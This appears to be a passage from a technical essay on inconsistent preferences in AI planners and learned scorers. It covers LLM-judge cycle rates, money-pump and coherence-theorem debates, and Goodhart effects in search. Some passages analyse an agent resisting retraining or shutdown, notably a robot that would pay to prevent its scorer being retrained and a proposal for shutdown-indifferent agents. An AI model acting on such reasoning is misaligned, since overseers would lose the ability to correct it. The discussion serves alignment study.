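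Swapping the order of the two answers changed each model's accuracy by at most two percentage points. Many individual verdicts could still have flipped, because accuracy stays about the same when roughly as many flips correct a verdict as introduce an error. A planner's choice between two plans could therefore still depend on their order.

People's preferences can also be inconsistent. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that the way a screen displays the options influences which one people prefer.

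### Scores that change with time or context

Lambert also points out that reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward for each state and action, but people's preferences change over time. They can change even while someone is labelling a long series of examples, though a reward model usually treats the labels as independent.

If a scorer changes, an agent may undo its own work. Suppose a household robot retrains its scorer each night on the family's latest comments, and the books start out sorted by size. On Monday, books sorted by colour score 6 and books sorted by size score 5, so the robot sorts them by colour. On Tuesday the scores are reversed, and the robot sorts them by size again. If half a point is deducted for the effort of each sorting, the robot still gains half a point each day by that day's scorer, and it can go on for ever if the scores keep reversing. Yet after two days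 the books are back in their original order, and the robot has lost a whole point for effort.

An agent can want different things at different times and still have consistent preferences. A robot that opens the blinds every morning and closes them every evening may be following one fixed score for the whole day. The bookshelf example is inconsistent because the two scorers score the same future differently. Monday's scorer ranks having the books sorted by colour on Tuesday above having them sorted by size, and Tuesday's scorer reverses that ranking.

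A score can express inconsistent preferences even if nobody retrains the scorer. Suppose a robot can finish a small job worth 10 points in 10 days or a large one worth 15 points in 12 days, and it divides each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. At the start, the small job is worth $10/11 \approx 0.91$ and the large one $15/13 \approx 1.15$, so the robot starts on the large one. Ten days later, suppose the robot could finish the small job immediately. The small job is now worth 10 and the large one, still two days from completion, is worth $15/3 = 5$, so the robot abandons the large job for the small one.

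A constant discount factor prevents this. At 0.9 per day, a two-day delay always multiplies a reward by 0.81, so the large job is worth more than the small one on both days. A planner with a short horizon can still reverse its choice in much the same way, because rewards that were beyond its horizon start to count as time passes.

### Adjustments for uncertainty

Designers sometimes train several scorers and treat disagreement between them as a warning, for example by subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their mean. Suppose ten scorers all rate plan X at 0, while nine rate plan Y at 0 and one rates it at 10. Y has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10 - 1} = 3$, so its adjusted score is −2. The planner picks X, although nine scorers rate the plans equally and the tenth rates Y higher.

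The caution may still be worthwhile, since a lone high score can easily be a mistake. But the rule can break the independence axiom. Suppose nine scorers rate a plan Z at 0 and the tenth, which rated Y highly, rates it at −10. Z's adjusted score is $-1 - 3 = -4$. If the planner can toss a coin to choose between Y and Z, each scorer rates the toss at the average of its scores for the two plans, which is 0 for all ten. The toss therefore gets an adjusted score of 0, higher than either plan. Once the coin has landed, the planner has to carry out a plan that scores −2 or −4, even though another toss would still score 0.

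Whether this happens depends on the order of the arithmetic. If the planner adjusts each outcome's score before averaging, the toss gets −3. Every outcome then has one fixed number, so the preferences are consistent, and the planner still picks X over Y.

The rule also depends on where each scorer puts its zero, and comparison labels don't determine that. Suppose the tenth scorer subtracts 10 from every plan. Its preferences stay the same, but it now rates X at −10 and Y at 0. X's adjusted score becomes −4, Y's becomes 0, and the planner switches to Y. To avoid this, designers need to put the scorers on a common scale, for example by having each one score the same reference plan at 0.

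### Value estimates that disagree with their own look-ahead

The value of a state should match the values of the states the agent can reach from it. For an agent that always takes the best action, this requirement is the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching $s'$. A trained network satisfies the equation only approximately, because it estimates each state separately.

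Suppose a robot is in a corridor, which its network values at 0.65. The room on the left, valued at 0.7, leads only to a cupboard, valued at 0.5, or back to the corridor. The room on the right, valued at 0.6, leads to a kitchen, valued at 0.75. There is no discounting, and there are no rewards along the way. Two planners use this network and differ only in how far they search. The one that searches one move ahead goes left. The one that searches two moves ahead goes right, because its search reaches the kitchen.

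The one-move planner also gets stuck. From the left-hand room, the corridor looks better than the cupboard, so the robot goes back to the corridor. From there, the left-hand room looks best again. The network rates each move as the best available, so the robot walks back and forth indefinitely.

When searches to different depths give conflicting estimates, at least one estimate is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. Deeper search helped KataGo against the ring attack, but in some games, called pathological, it makes errors more likely. A planner with limited time may also search to different depths at different times, so its choice can depend on how busy its processor is.

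Training can reduce these disagreements by moving each estimate towards the value calculated from the next states. But if the planner's model of the world is wrong, the estimates can agree with each other, satisfying the Bellman equation exactly, and still be wrong.

### How often judges produce cycles

Of the five problems, cycles are the easiest to count. In every set of three options without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two. If option $i$ beats $s_i$ of the others, it therefore comes top in $\binom{s_i}{2}$ triples. The number of cycles among $n$ options is

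$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

For example, if five plans win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, $6 + 1 + 1 = 8$ of the 10 triples have a clear winner and the other two are cycles. A judge that flips a coin for every comparison produces cycles in 25% of triples on average.

Researchers have measured this share for language models judging several kinds of text. Xu and colleagues used answers to a wide range of instructions, and Jahan and colleagues used long answers to questions. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare summaries of news articles for coherence. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports the share for GPT-4o when it graded its preferences on a five-point scale. In *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026), models judged which of two software licences is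 more permissive.

| Judge | Options compared | Triples that form a cycle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 21–23% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Long answers | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4-Scout | Long answers | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
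| GPT-4o, five-point scale | Chatbot answers | 2.0% | *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* |
| Four models | Summaries | 0.8–4.1% | Gupta and Kumar |
| Several models | Software licences | 1% | *Structuring license permissiveness* |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than random choice. Xu and colleagues suspect that it couldn't tell the answers apart and mostly followed biases such as sensitivity to the order of presentation. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles about 4% of the time when the three answers came from models of clearly different ability, and 8.5% of the time when the models were close. This is a problem for planners because their best proposals are often close in quality.

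A low average rate of cycles can hide articles with many of them. Gupta and Kumar's judges produced at least one cycle on a third to a half of the articles. On the worst article, one judge produced 17 cycles among the 56 triples of eight summaries; the maximum possible is 20. Removing the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible did not reliably improve agreement with human rankings. Gupta and Kumar conclude that most of the cycles were scattered noise.

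Some of this noise averages out. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among their 20 models after averaging each pair's results over all the instructions. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) examined ten Llama models' choices between gambles, using two tests that allow for random variation. One test checks whether majority choices form a cycle. The other checks whether a mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the answers. Only one model failed both tests. The three raters with rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would fail the majority test and pass the mixture test.

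A low rate of cycles is weak evidence of accuracy. Jahan and colleagues' three judges agreed with people on 68% to 69% of comparisons, although Gemini-2.5-flash produced three times as many cycles as GPT-4o. A low rate also doesn't show that a judge will give the same ranking twice. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, point out that a judge could make up a random ranking on each run and answer every comparison from it. This would produce no cycles, but the rankings would change from run to run. They had three small models decide which people most urgently needed housing or emergency care. The Qwen model gave the most stable rankings on all four sets of cases, but also the most cycles on three of them.

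Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cycles stayed about the same as they included more people. They contrast this with a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores, in which the share falls towards zero. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because they varied the number of people by drawing random subsets of the same group, and a random subset has the same expected share of cycles as the whole group. For the same reason, a planner's designers can estimate a judge's share of cycles from a small sample of proposals.

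Individual people seem to have few cycles in their preferences. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 participants made fully transitive choices within every group of budgets, but only 26 kept the same order when the researchers transformed the budgets, so context was a much larger source of inconsistency. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found that most participants were close to consistent and only a minority violated transitivity. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) found an average rate of violations due to transitivity of 7.7%. Inconsistent human labels are therefore more likely to come from people changing their minds and from pooling different people's labels than from cycles in one person's preferences.

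With 256 proposals there are about 2.8 million triples, so even a judge whose preferences form a cycle in only 1% of triples would produce about 28,000 cycles. Most would involve plans the planner was never going to choose. But if the leading proposals formed a cycle, the planner's choice would depend on the order in which they were compared.

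## Whether a capable planner must have consistent preferences

A planner whose choice depends on the order in which it compares options hasn't necessarily lost anything. The usual argument against inconsistent preferences is that someone could exploit them to take an agent's money. Many writers on AI safety go further and predict that any sufficiently capable agent will have consistent preferences, because otherwise it would keep giving up things it values.

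### Money pumps for cycles

Suppose a coffee drinker can have one, two or three lumps of sugar. She can't taste a difference of one lump, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three to keep her sugar intake down. But she can taste a difference of two lumps and has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three lumps to one. The example comes from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends the axioms of expected utility.

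In the standard money pump, she starts with the one-lump cup. A trader offers her the three-lump cup for it, then the two-lump cup for that, and finally her original cup back for the two-lump cup and a penny. She prefers what she is offered each time, so she accepts every trade and ends up with the cup she started with and a penny less.

Gustafsson considers this version weak because it works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that she would accept the last one. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with one lump and a penny less. She prefers three lumps to that, so she makes the first trade, refuses the second and pays nothing.

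A better version asks for the money first. The trader makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Pay a penny and keep the one-lump cup.
2. Swap it for the two-lump cup.
3. Swap it for the three-lump cup.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps her cup for free. But she would accept the third, because she prefers three lumps to one. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between two lumps and three, and she would take two. So at the first offer, she is choosing between two lumps and one lump minus a penny. She prefers one lump to two by more than a penny, so she pays. This time, looking ahead leads her to pay for a cup she already had. If a small payment never changes her ranking, a longer series of offers can take more than $1,000,000 from her.

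Gustafsson needs several premises to conclude that her preferences are irrational:

- If someone prefers one option to another, there is some small cost they would accept to get it.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- A rational person predicts her own later choices and takes them into account.
- What it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen, and not on offers already refused. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
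- The series of offers is possible.
- If some preferences would force a person to act irrationally in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational, however unlikely the situation is.

The premise about predicting later choices is less demanding than it looks. In this money pump, the recommended choice ends the trading, so the agent only has to trust that it will choose rationally as long as it has made no mistakes. In many other money pumps, it has to trust that it would still choose rationally after making one.

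The last premise matters most for planners. Gustafsson says explicitly that the argument doesn't aim to show that cycles are likely to do harm, but designers mostly want to know what will happen to their system. A robot that folds laundry may never meet such a trader, but it can still lose time and energy, like the robot that walked back and forth between a corridor and a room.

The coffee drinker could also try to escape by describing the outcomes more finely. If she ranked "one lump minus a penny, when I could have kept the penny" below two lumps, she would refuse the first offer. Gustafsson replies that if people may draw any distinction they like, no sequence of choices could ever count as irrational. He treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This blocks the escape, but we then need a view about which preferences are rational before the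 argument starts.

### Money pumps for gaps

An agent that prefers neither of two options is either indifferent between them or has a preferential gap. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option would make the agent prefer that option. If it has a preferential gap, some small improvements would not. The completeness axiom allows indifference but rules out preferential gaps.

A scorer that gives every outcome one number never produces a gap in a planner's preferences. A gap can appear when a planner has two scorers and prefers one plan to another only if both rate it higher. Suppose they rate plan A at 7 and 3, and plan B at 3 and 7, so the planner prefers neither. If a slightly worse version of A is rated 6.9 and 2.9, the planner prefers A to it but still has no preference between it and B.

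If this planner accepts any proposal that isn't worse than its current plan, it may swap A for B and then B for A−, which both scorers rate below A. It could then keep alternating between ever worse versions of B and A. Its preferences permit these swaps but don't require them, so it might equally well stop at B.

Gustafsson therefore constructs a pump in which the agent has to pay. Suppose an agent has an apple and has a gap between apples and oranges, which a penny or two either way doesn't close. A trader makes up to four offers, and again accepting any of them ends the trading:

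1. Pay a penny and keep the apple.
2. Pay two pennies and keep the apple.
3. Swap the apple for an orange.
4. Swap the apple for an orange and pay a penny as well.

The agent might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so refusing the third could leave it with an orange minus a penny. That is worse than the orange it would get by accepting the third, and refusing couldn't get it anything it prefers to an orange. It therefore accepts the third offer. This makes the second offer a choice between an orange and an apple minus two pennies, and the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with an apple minus two pennies, and couldn't get it anything it prefers to an apple minus one penny. So it accepts the first offer and pays the penny, although it could have kept the apple for free by refusing every offer.

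This argument needs a principle of caution that forbids choosing an option that could turn out worse than the alternative and couldn't turn out better. Gustafsson derives the cases of this principle he needs from separability and three further premises. The first is that it is irrational to pass up an option knowingly and then choose a slightly worse version of it. The second is that, if an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational sequence of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. The third is that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent later does. He also assumes that gaps are symmetrical, so if the agent still has a gap between the apple and the orange when the apple is made slightly worse, it also has one when the orange is made slightly worse.

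### What representation theorems leave out

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a representation theorem, meaning it shows which preferences fit a utility function. It includes nothing about traders or losses, so it can't show that an agent loses anything by breaking an axiom. A related theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, but it includes nothing about losses either. Money pump arguments are meant to show that breaking an axiom leads to losses, but they need extra premises that someone could reject.

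In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that AI safety writers had cited and concluded that none of them is a coherence theorem. By a coherence theorem he means a proof that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.

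The complete class theorem is the closest candidate for a proof that a capable planner must have consistent preferences. It states that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of above-zero probabilities to the circumstances the agent might face. But the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent needs them.

One critic in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* compared the title to claiming that there are no voting impossibility theorems, since Arrow's theorem also rests on assumptions. This is a fair complaint about the title, but it doesn't answer the paper's objection, because designers might be able to make the missing assumption false.

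Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If the argument for completeness fails, those arguments don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump.

### A rule that avoids the pump

Thornley's main objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down.

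In the four-offer example, an agent with this rule can refuse to pay the first penny. After turning down an apple minus one penny, it won't accept an apple minus two pennies. If it then turns down an orange, it won't accept an orange minus a penny. So it ends up with either an apple or an orange and pays nothing. The planner with two scorers could follow the rule by remembering the plans it has passed up and rejecting any proposal that both scorers rate below one of those plans. That would stop its plans from getting steadily worse.

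Thornley argues that the rule never makes the agent act against a preference, provided it knows the offers in advance, looks ahead and has transitive preferences. Such an agent passes up an option only if something no worse will be available later, so it will still have an acceptable choice at that point.

The rule violates decision-tree separability, because it makes the agent's choice depend on offers that are no longer open. Gustafsson regards a past refusal as a sunk cost that should not affect the present choice, and he argues against escaping money pumps by sticking to a plan. But he is asking what rationality requires, while Thornley is asking how advanced AI systems will behave. An engineer could give a planner this rule without settling whether rationality requires separability.

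Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied that the gap in the proof is easy to fill. He argued that if an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle, and the complete class theorem supplies the rest of the proof. Thornley answered that his rule blocks those swaps. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that avoids domination without being a utility maximiser. He pointed out that a rock is never dominated only because it doesn't want anything. He also counted passing up free money as a form of domination.

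Another participant suggested an agent that follows Thornley's rule and wants more apples and more bananas but never compares the two. Suppose it has one apple and can swap it for a banana, then swap the banana for two apples. If it knows about both offers, it can accept them because it will end up with more apples. If it knows only about the first, it may refuse and miss the gain. A utility maximiser can also miss gains it doesn't know about, so this example doesn't show that gaps in preferences are the problem.

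The assumption that the agent knows the offers in advance matters more if its preferences aren't transitive. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. If it doesn't know what offers are coming, it may choose C over A, then pay a penny to get B and another to get A. Thornley accepted that this money pump seems to work on such an agent, and said he had become less sure that advanced AI systems would know the offers in advance. So there is a better case for expecting these systems to have transitive preferences than for expecting complete ones.

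### Whether the rule completes the preferences

Several people objected that Thornley's rule just makes the agent's preferences complete. Once the agent has turned down an apple, it will always choose an orange over an apple minus a penny. They asked how this differs from preferring the orange.

Thornley agreed that there is no difference if a preference is just a reliable choice. But he suggested that a preference might require more, such as a readiness to raise the chance of getting the better option whenever possible. He added that it also matters whether an agent fills in all the gaps in its preferences at the start or only when a series of offers makes it do so.

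The agent's choice between an orange and an apple minus a penny depends on what it has already turned down. If it has turned down an apple, it will choose the orange. If it has turned down an orange plus a penny, it won't accept a plain orange, so it will choose the apple minus a penny. A utility function over fruit and money can fit both choices only if it gives the two options equal utility. By the same reasoning, an orange and an apple must have equal utility. But then an apple would be worth no more than an apple minus a penny, and the agent prefers the apple. So no such function fits the agent in every history, although one may fit any single run.

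Someone in the discussion conjectured that these agents behave as if they picked a utility function at random at the start and then kept to it. For the planner with two scorers, this would mean picking one scorer, or some weighting of the two. Nobody there proved the conjecture, but it would explain why the agent can look consistent when we watch it only once.

The question matters in practice because Thornley wants to build agents with preference gaps on purpose. An agent with a goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't do much for the goal afterwards. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between plans that end in shutdown at the same time. A delivery robot trained this way prefers making ten deliveries before a noon shutdown to making eight, but has a gap between a noon shutdown and an evening one, so it has no reason to spend resources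 delaying shutdown. If capable agents tend to fill in their gaps, the robot might come to prefer the later shutdown, and the proposal would fail.

### Preferences over whole histories

Even if every capable agent did maximise expected utility, we might learn little about its behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ an action, and define

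$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would take action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent gets the highest possible utility at every step by doing what it would have done anyway. A robot that only twitches maximises utility perfectly in this sense, and so does the coffee drinker when she hands over her penny.

Shah argues that coherence alone doesn't imply that an agent is dangerous. People worry about agents that pursue goals because such agents may gather resources and resist being switched off. The twitching robot is coherent but does neither. Shah thinks we probably will build agents with goals, but he argues that the reason to expect this must come from facts about how people build AI, not from coherence alone.

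In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez accepts the logic but asks when it is useful to describe something as a utility maximiser. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over can predict the twitching robot. A program that models the whole world and works out which twitch maximises the robot's utility would be longer and no more accurate. But a chess program is usually easier to predict by asking which move helps it win than by working through its code by hand. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximiser, and he expects most such systems to seek things like computing power and survival.

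Shah replied that this standard is too broad, because many people find it easiest to predict their laptops' behaviour by imagining that the laptops want something, yet laptops pose no risk of a takeover. A commenter answered that the standard should cover harmless things such as mice, and that the danger grows with the system's power as an optimiser. Another objected that you can't apply the standard to a proposed AI design until you have worked out how it would behave, and by then you no longer need the standard.

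Grace (2021) argues instead, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour from the outside needn't match the preferences that produce it. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by restricting the membership to evenings. We could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence. But if it wants a better membership and lower spending, and weights these aims differently in different comparisons, it has wasted some of the user's money by its own standards. The program or its makers would then have a reason to change it.

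Grace expects agents to become more goal-directed as their preferences become more consistent. Suppose an agent is sometimes willing to trade 10 blue balls for a red one and sometimes 15. If it becomes consistent, it will more likely settle on a rate of about 12 than come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less, so it will pursue the balls more effectively. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward consistency is, and she notes that humans still have inconsistent preferences after hundreds of thousands of years.

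Shah and Grace both accept that an agent that weakly has goals may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. Shah doubts the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned whether the later step, from weakly having goals to pursuing them more consistently, is clear enough to assess, because nobody has a good account of what an agent's internal preferences are apart from its behaviour. He compared utility to a video-game character's health points, which are related to real health but would be little help in designing an artificial liver.

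Training could give an agent the missing goals. A later commenter on Shah's argument pointed out that reinforcement learning often rewards results, so it will weed out an agent that goes round in circles, even if some utility function over histories would justify its behavior. Another commenter agreed that this is a reason to expect agents that care about outcomes, but noted that it is the kind of extra premise Shah was asking for.

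### Scores on final states only

Shah's construction depends on giving utility to each action as it happens. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) instead assigns value only to the state at a final time $T$, with no rewards along the way. In its setting, the current state and action fully determine the next state, and the agent's policy can depend only on the time and the current state.

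We can then work backwards from the end. The value of a state $s$ at time $t$ is the highest value among the states the agent can reach next:

$$V(s,t) = \max_{s' \text{ reachable from } s} V(s',t+1)$$

A policy is optimal if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose a robot can enter a building by the front door or the side door, and both doors lead to either of two prize rooms, A and B, where the process ends. If an optimal policy goes to A from the front door, A must be worth at least as much as B. If it also goes to B from the side door, B must be worth at least as much as A, so the rooms must have equal value. In that case, every policy is optimal. An optimal planner would never behave this way if its scorer ranked one room above the other, so coherence rules out some behaviour in this setting.

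The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the designers can freely choose rewards along the way, any policy can again be optimal, as in Shah's construction. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a planner that adds up learned step scores, like the one Bakshi and Bose used for the drawer task. Recording the agent's history in the state has a similar effect. If the designers give 3 extra points for walking straight ahead, "room A from the front door" and "room A from the side door" become different final states, and the policy may then be optimal. The theorem also doesn't rule out any policy if the agent always starts in the same place and only one path leads to each state, because every path is then the best way to reach its final state.

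The setting has no chance events, so it doesn't test the axioms about gambles. It also excludes agents that follow Thornley's rule, since they have to remember what they turned down. In the discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a commenter objected that Wentworth and Lorell assume a value for each outcome, when the usual aim of a coherence theorem is to derive such values from preferences. This assumption limits what the theorem shows about agents in general, but it matters less for a planner whose designers have already given it a scorer for final states.

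### Planning against a broken scorer

These arguments help with the dispute about how a planner will behave when its search exploits errors in a learned scorer. A researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture argued that the planner would choose plans that fit noise in the scorer, so it would act incoherently rather than pursue a stable alien goal. On this view, the scorer's accuracy limits how effectively the agent can act. A commenter replied that the best decisions under any utility function are coherent, so a broken scorer would more likely produce an agent that competently pursues something bizarre, such as particular sensor readings. The commenter accepted that a scorer with enough sudden jumps might produce wild behaviour, but saw no reason to expect this in general.

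A fixed scorer might wrongly give 50 points for standing at the east end of a corridor and 49 for standing at the west end, while every sensible outcome scores below 10. A planner that always finds the highest-scoring plan would go to the east end and stay there. Its preferences would be consistent, as the commenter expects, and anyone who knew about the two errors could easily predict what it would do.

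Now suppose the search is less thorough. At each step the robot plans from scratch, finds only one of the two ends, at random, and takes a step towards it, so it wanders about the corridor. The Conjecture researcher would be right about how this looks, but the wandering comes from the search, since the scorer hasn't changed. A modest improvement to the search stops the wandering. If the planner keeps its best plan from one step to the next, it will change direction at most once, from west to east.

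The claim that an inaccurate scorer limits the agent's power doesn't hold for this robot either. To reach the east end, it needs an accurate model of the corridor, but not of what its designers want. The claim is more plausible if the planner's world model is also learned. The search may then find plans that score well only because the model mispredicts their results, and those plans will fail when the robot tries them.

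Retraining the scorer as the agent acts makes the researcher's prediction more likely to come true. Suppose people see the robot standing at the east end, label this as bad and retrain the scorer overnight. The next day the robot goes to the west end, they correct that too, and on the third day it finds another error. Its preferences are consistent on each day, but over the three days it pursues three unrelated things. No fixed score for its position at the end of the day explains this behaviour. A score over whole histories would explain it, as Shah showed, but wouldn't help anyone predict the fourth day. The money-pump argument doesn't count against the robot, because Gustafsson assumes that an agent's preferences stay the same throughout the series of offers.

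Retraining can also fail in a way that fits neither prediction. The Conjecture researcher notes that an agent that does badly for a while may train its scorer to rate everything as bad. If every outcome gets the same low score, every plan is optimal, which is the case that Wentworth and Lorell's theorem leaves open. The robot's preferences are then consistent, but it doesn't pursue anything, and its behaviour depends on how the planner breaks ties.

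The outcome also depends on whether the planner can foresee the retraining. In the earlier bookshelf example, suppose the robot expects Tuesday's scorer to make it sort the books by size again. Monday's scorer gives that future 4.5, after subtracting half a point for the extra effort, and gives a future without retraining 6. The robot would therefore give up to 1.5 points to prevent the retraining. The pressure towards consistency that Grace describes could lead an agent to resist correction in this way. A planner whose model of the world leaves out its own training can't plan to prevent retraining, so it will re-sort the books each time its scorer changes.

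## Why harder search magnifies a scorer's errors

A broken scorer does no harm until the search finds a plan that the scorer overrates. Harder search makes this more likely, even if the scorer is right on average, because a planner that picks the plan with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is much too high.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner compares three plans that are all worth 0, using a scorer whose errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The plan with the highest score is the one whose error happens to be highest, so its score averages 0.85 even though the plan is worth 0. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it results from choosing the option with the highest estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased.

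The largest error grows with the number of proposals. The scorer overrates the winner by 1.54 on average with 10 proposals, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. The growth slows because extreme errors are rare under a normal distribution.

Search can't find a better plan in this example because all the plans are equally good. Now suppose their true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the errors. The table shows the results for the plan with the highest score.

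| Proposals | Overrating if all plans are equally good | Winner's score if true values vary | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Search now helps, but half of the winner's score is error. In general, if the true value $V$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma_V^2$, and the error has mean 0 and variance $\sigma_X^2$, a plan with score $s$ is worth on average

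$$E[V \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, s$$

If the errors vary three times as much as the true values, the top-scoring of 100 proposals gets a score of 7.93 but has a true value of 0.79. That is a small gain for so much search, but it is still better than picking a plan at random.

Large differences between plans weaken the curse. When three plans have true values one standard deviation apart, the planner finds the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54. At two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation that had made the overrating only 0.22 and 0.05 in the original paper.

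Smith and Winkler correct for the curse by treating each score as evidence and combining it with what was known about such plans beforehand. For the plans in the table, this halves every score. The planner then predicts the right value for the plan it chooses, but its choice stays the same. The choice can change when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose plan A scores 4 with an error of standard deviation 1, and plan B scores 5 with an error of standard deviation 2. This method values A at 2 and B at 1, so the planner should choose A.

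Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, asked where the prior knowledge is supposed to come from. This is a serious problem for a learned scorer, because its designers would have to know how large its errors are on kinds of plans absent from its training data.

### KL divergence

The KL divergence used earlier to compare planners has an exact formula. If $Q(x)$ is the probability that the planner proposes plan $x$ and $P(x)$ is the probability that it ends up choosing $x$, the KL divergence is

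$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

For best-of-N, we can work it out by giving each plan a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, the share of possible proposals that score lower. A single random proposal is equally likely to have any rank. The best of $N$ has rank $u$ with density $N u^{N-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of this density gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

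This formula gives 1.40 for 10 proposals, 3.62 for 100, 4.5 for 256 and 5.91 for 1,000. The figure for the robot arm's planner was $\ln 256$, about 5.5, because it applies to picking one plan from a fixed set of 256, while this formula compares the winner with the distribution that the proposals come from.

The best of $N$ normally distributed scores grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so the benefit of search in the table grows roughly with the square root of the divergence. Experimenters therefore often plot results against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$.

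### When more search does harm

In the examples so far, extra search wastes effort at worst, but it can also lower the true value of the chosen plan. People often describe this with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimising a score can break its connection with the goal.

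- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect score also selects for noise, as in the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone.
- Extremal: selection pushes plans into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Longer answers may be better throughout a scorer's training data, for example, but an answer of fifty pages is not.
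- Causal: the planner's own action breaks the relationship. If people put flowers on the table after tidying, a scorer trained on photographs may learn to reward flowers. A robot that puts out flowers has not tidied anything.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals exploits the score, like the program that learned to beat KataGo.

The extremal kind can turn search from useful to harmful even when the score has no random error. Suppose a delivery robot's scorer counts the minutes a plan saves but leaves out damage to the parcels. A plan that saves $s$ minutes does $s^2/10$ points of damage, so it is worth $s - s^2/10$. Ordinary plans save at most 2 minutes and do at most 0.4 points of damage, so their scores are nearly right. A harder search finds a plan that saves 5 minutes and is worth 2.5, the most possible. An even harder search might find one that saves 10 minutes and is worth nothing,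 or one that saves 15 and is worth −7.5.

A scorer that omits something is especially dangerous when plans must divide a limited resource. If a cleaning robot has one hour and the scorer rewards only clean floors, each minute spent on the cupboards lowers the score. Hard search will find the plans that spend no time on the cupboards, even if nearly every ordinary plan spends some.

### Heavy-tailed errors

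Random errors can also make search harmful if a few of them are very large. Suppose the true values of plans have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A scorer is exactly right about 9,999 plans in 10,000 but mistakenly gives 1,000 points to the remaining plan, which is equally likely to be good or bad.

| Proposals | Chance that a mistake wins | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.54 |
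| 100 | 1.0% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.00 |

A planner with 1,000 proposals does well. With 100,000, it might as well choose at random.

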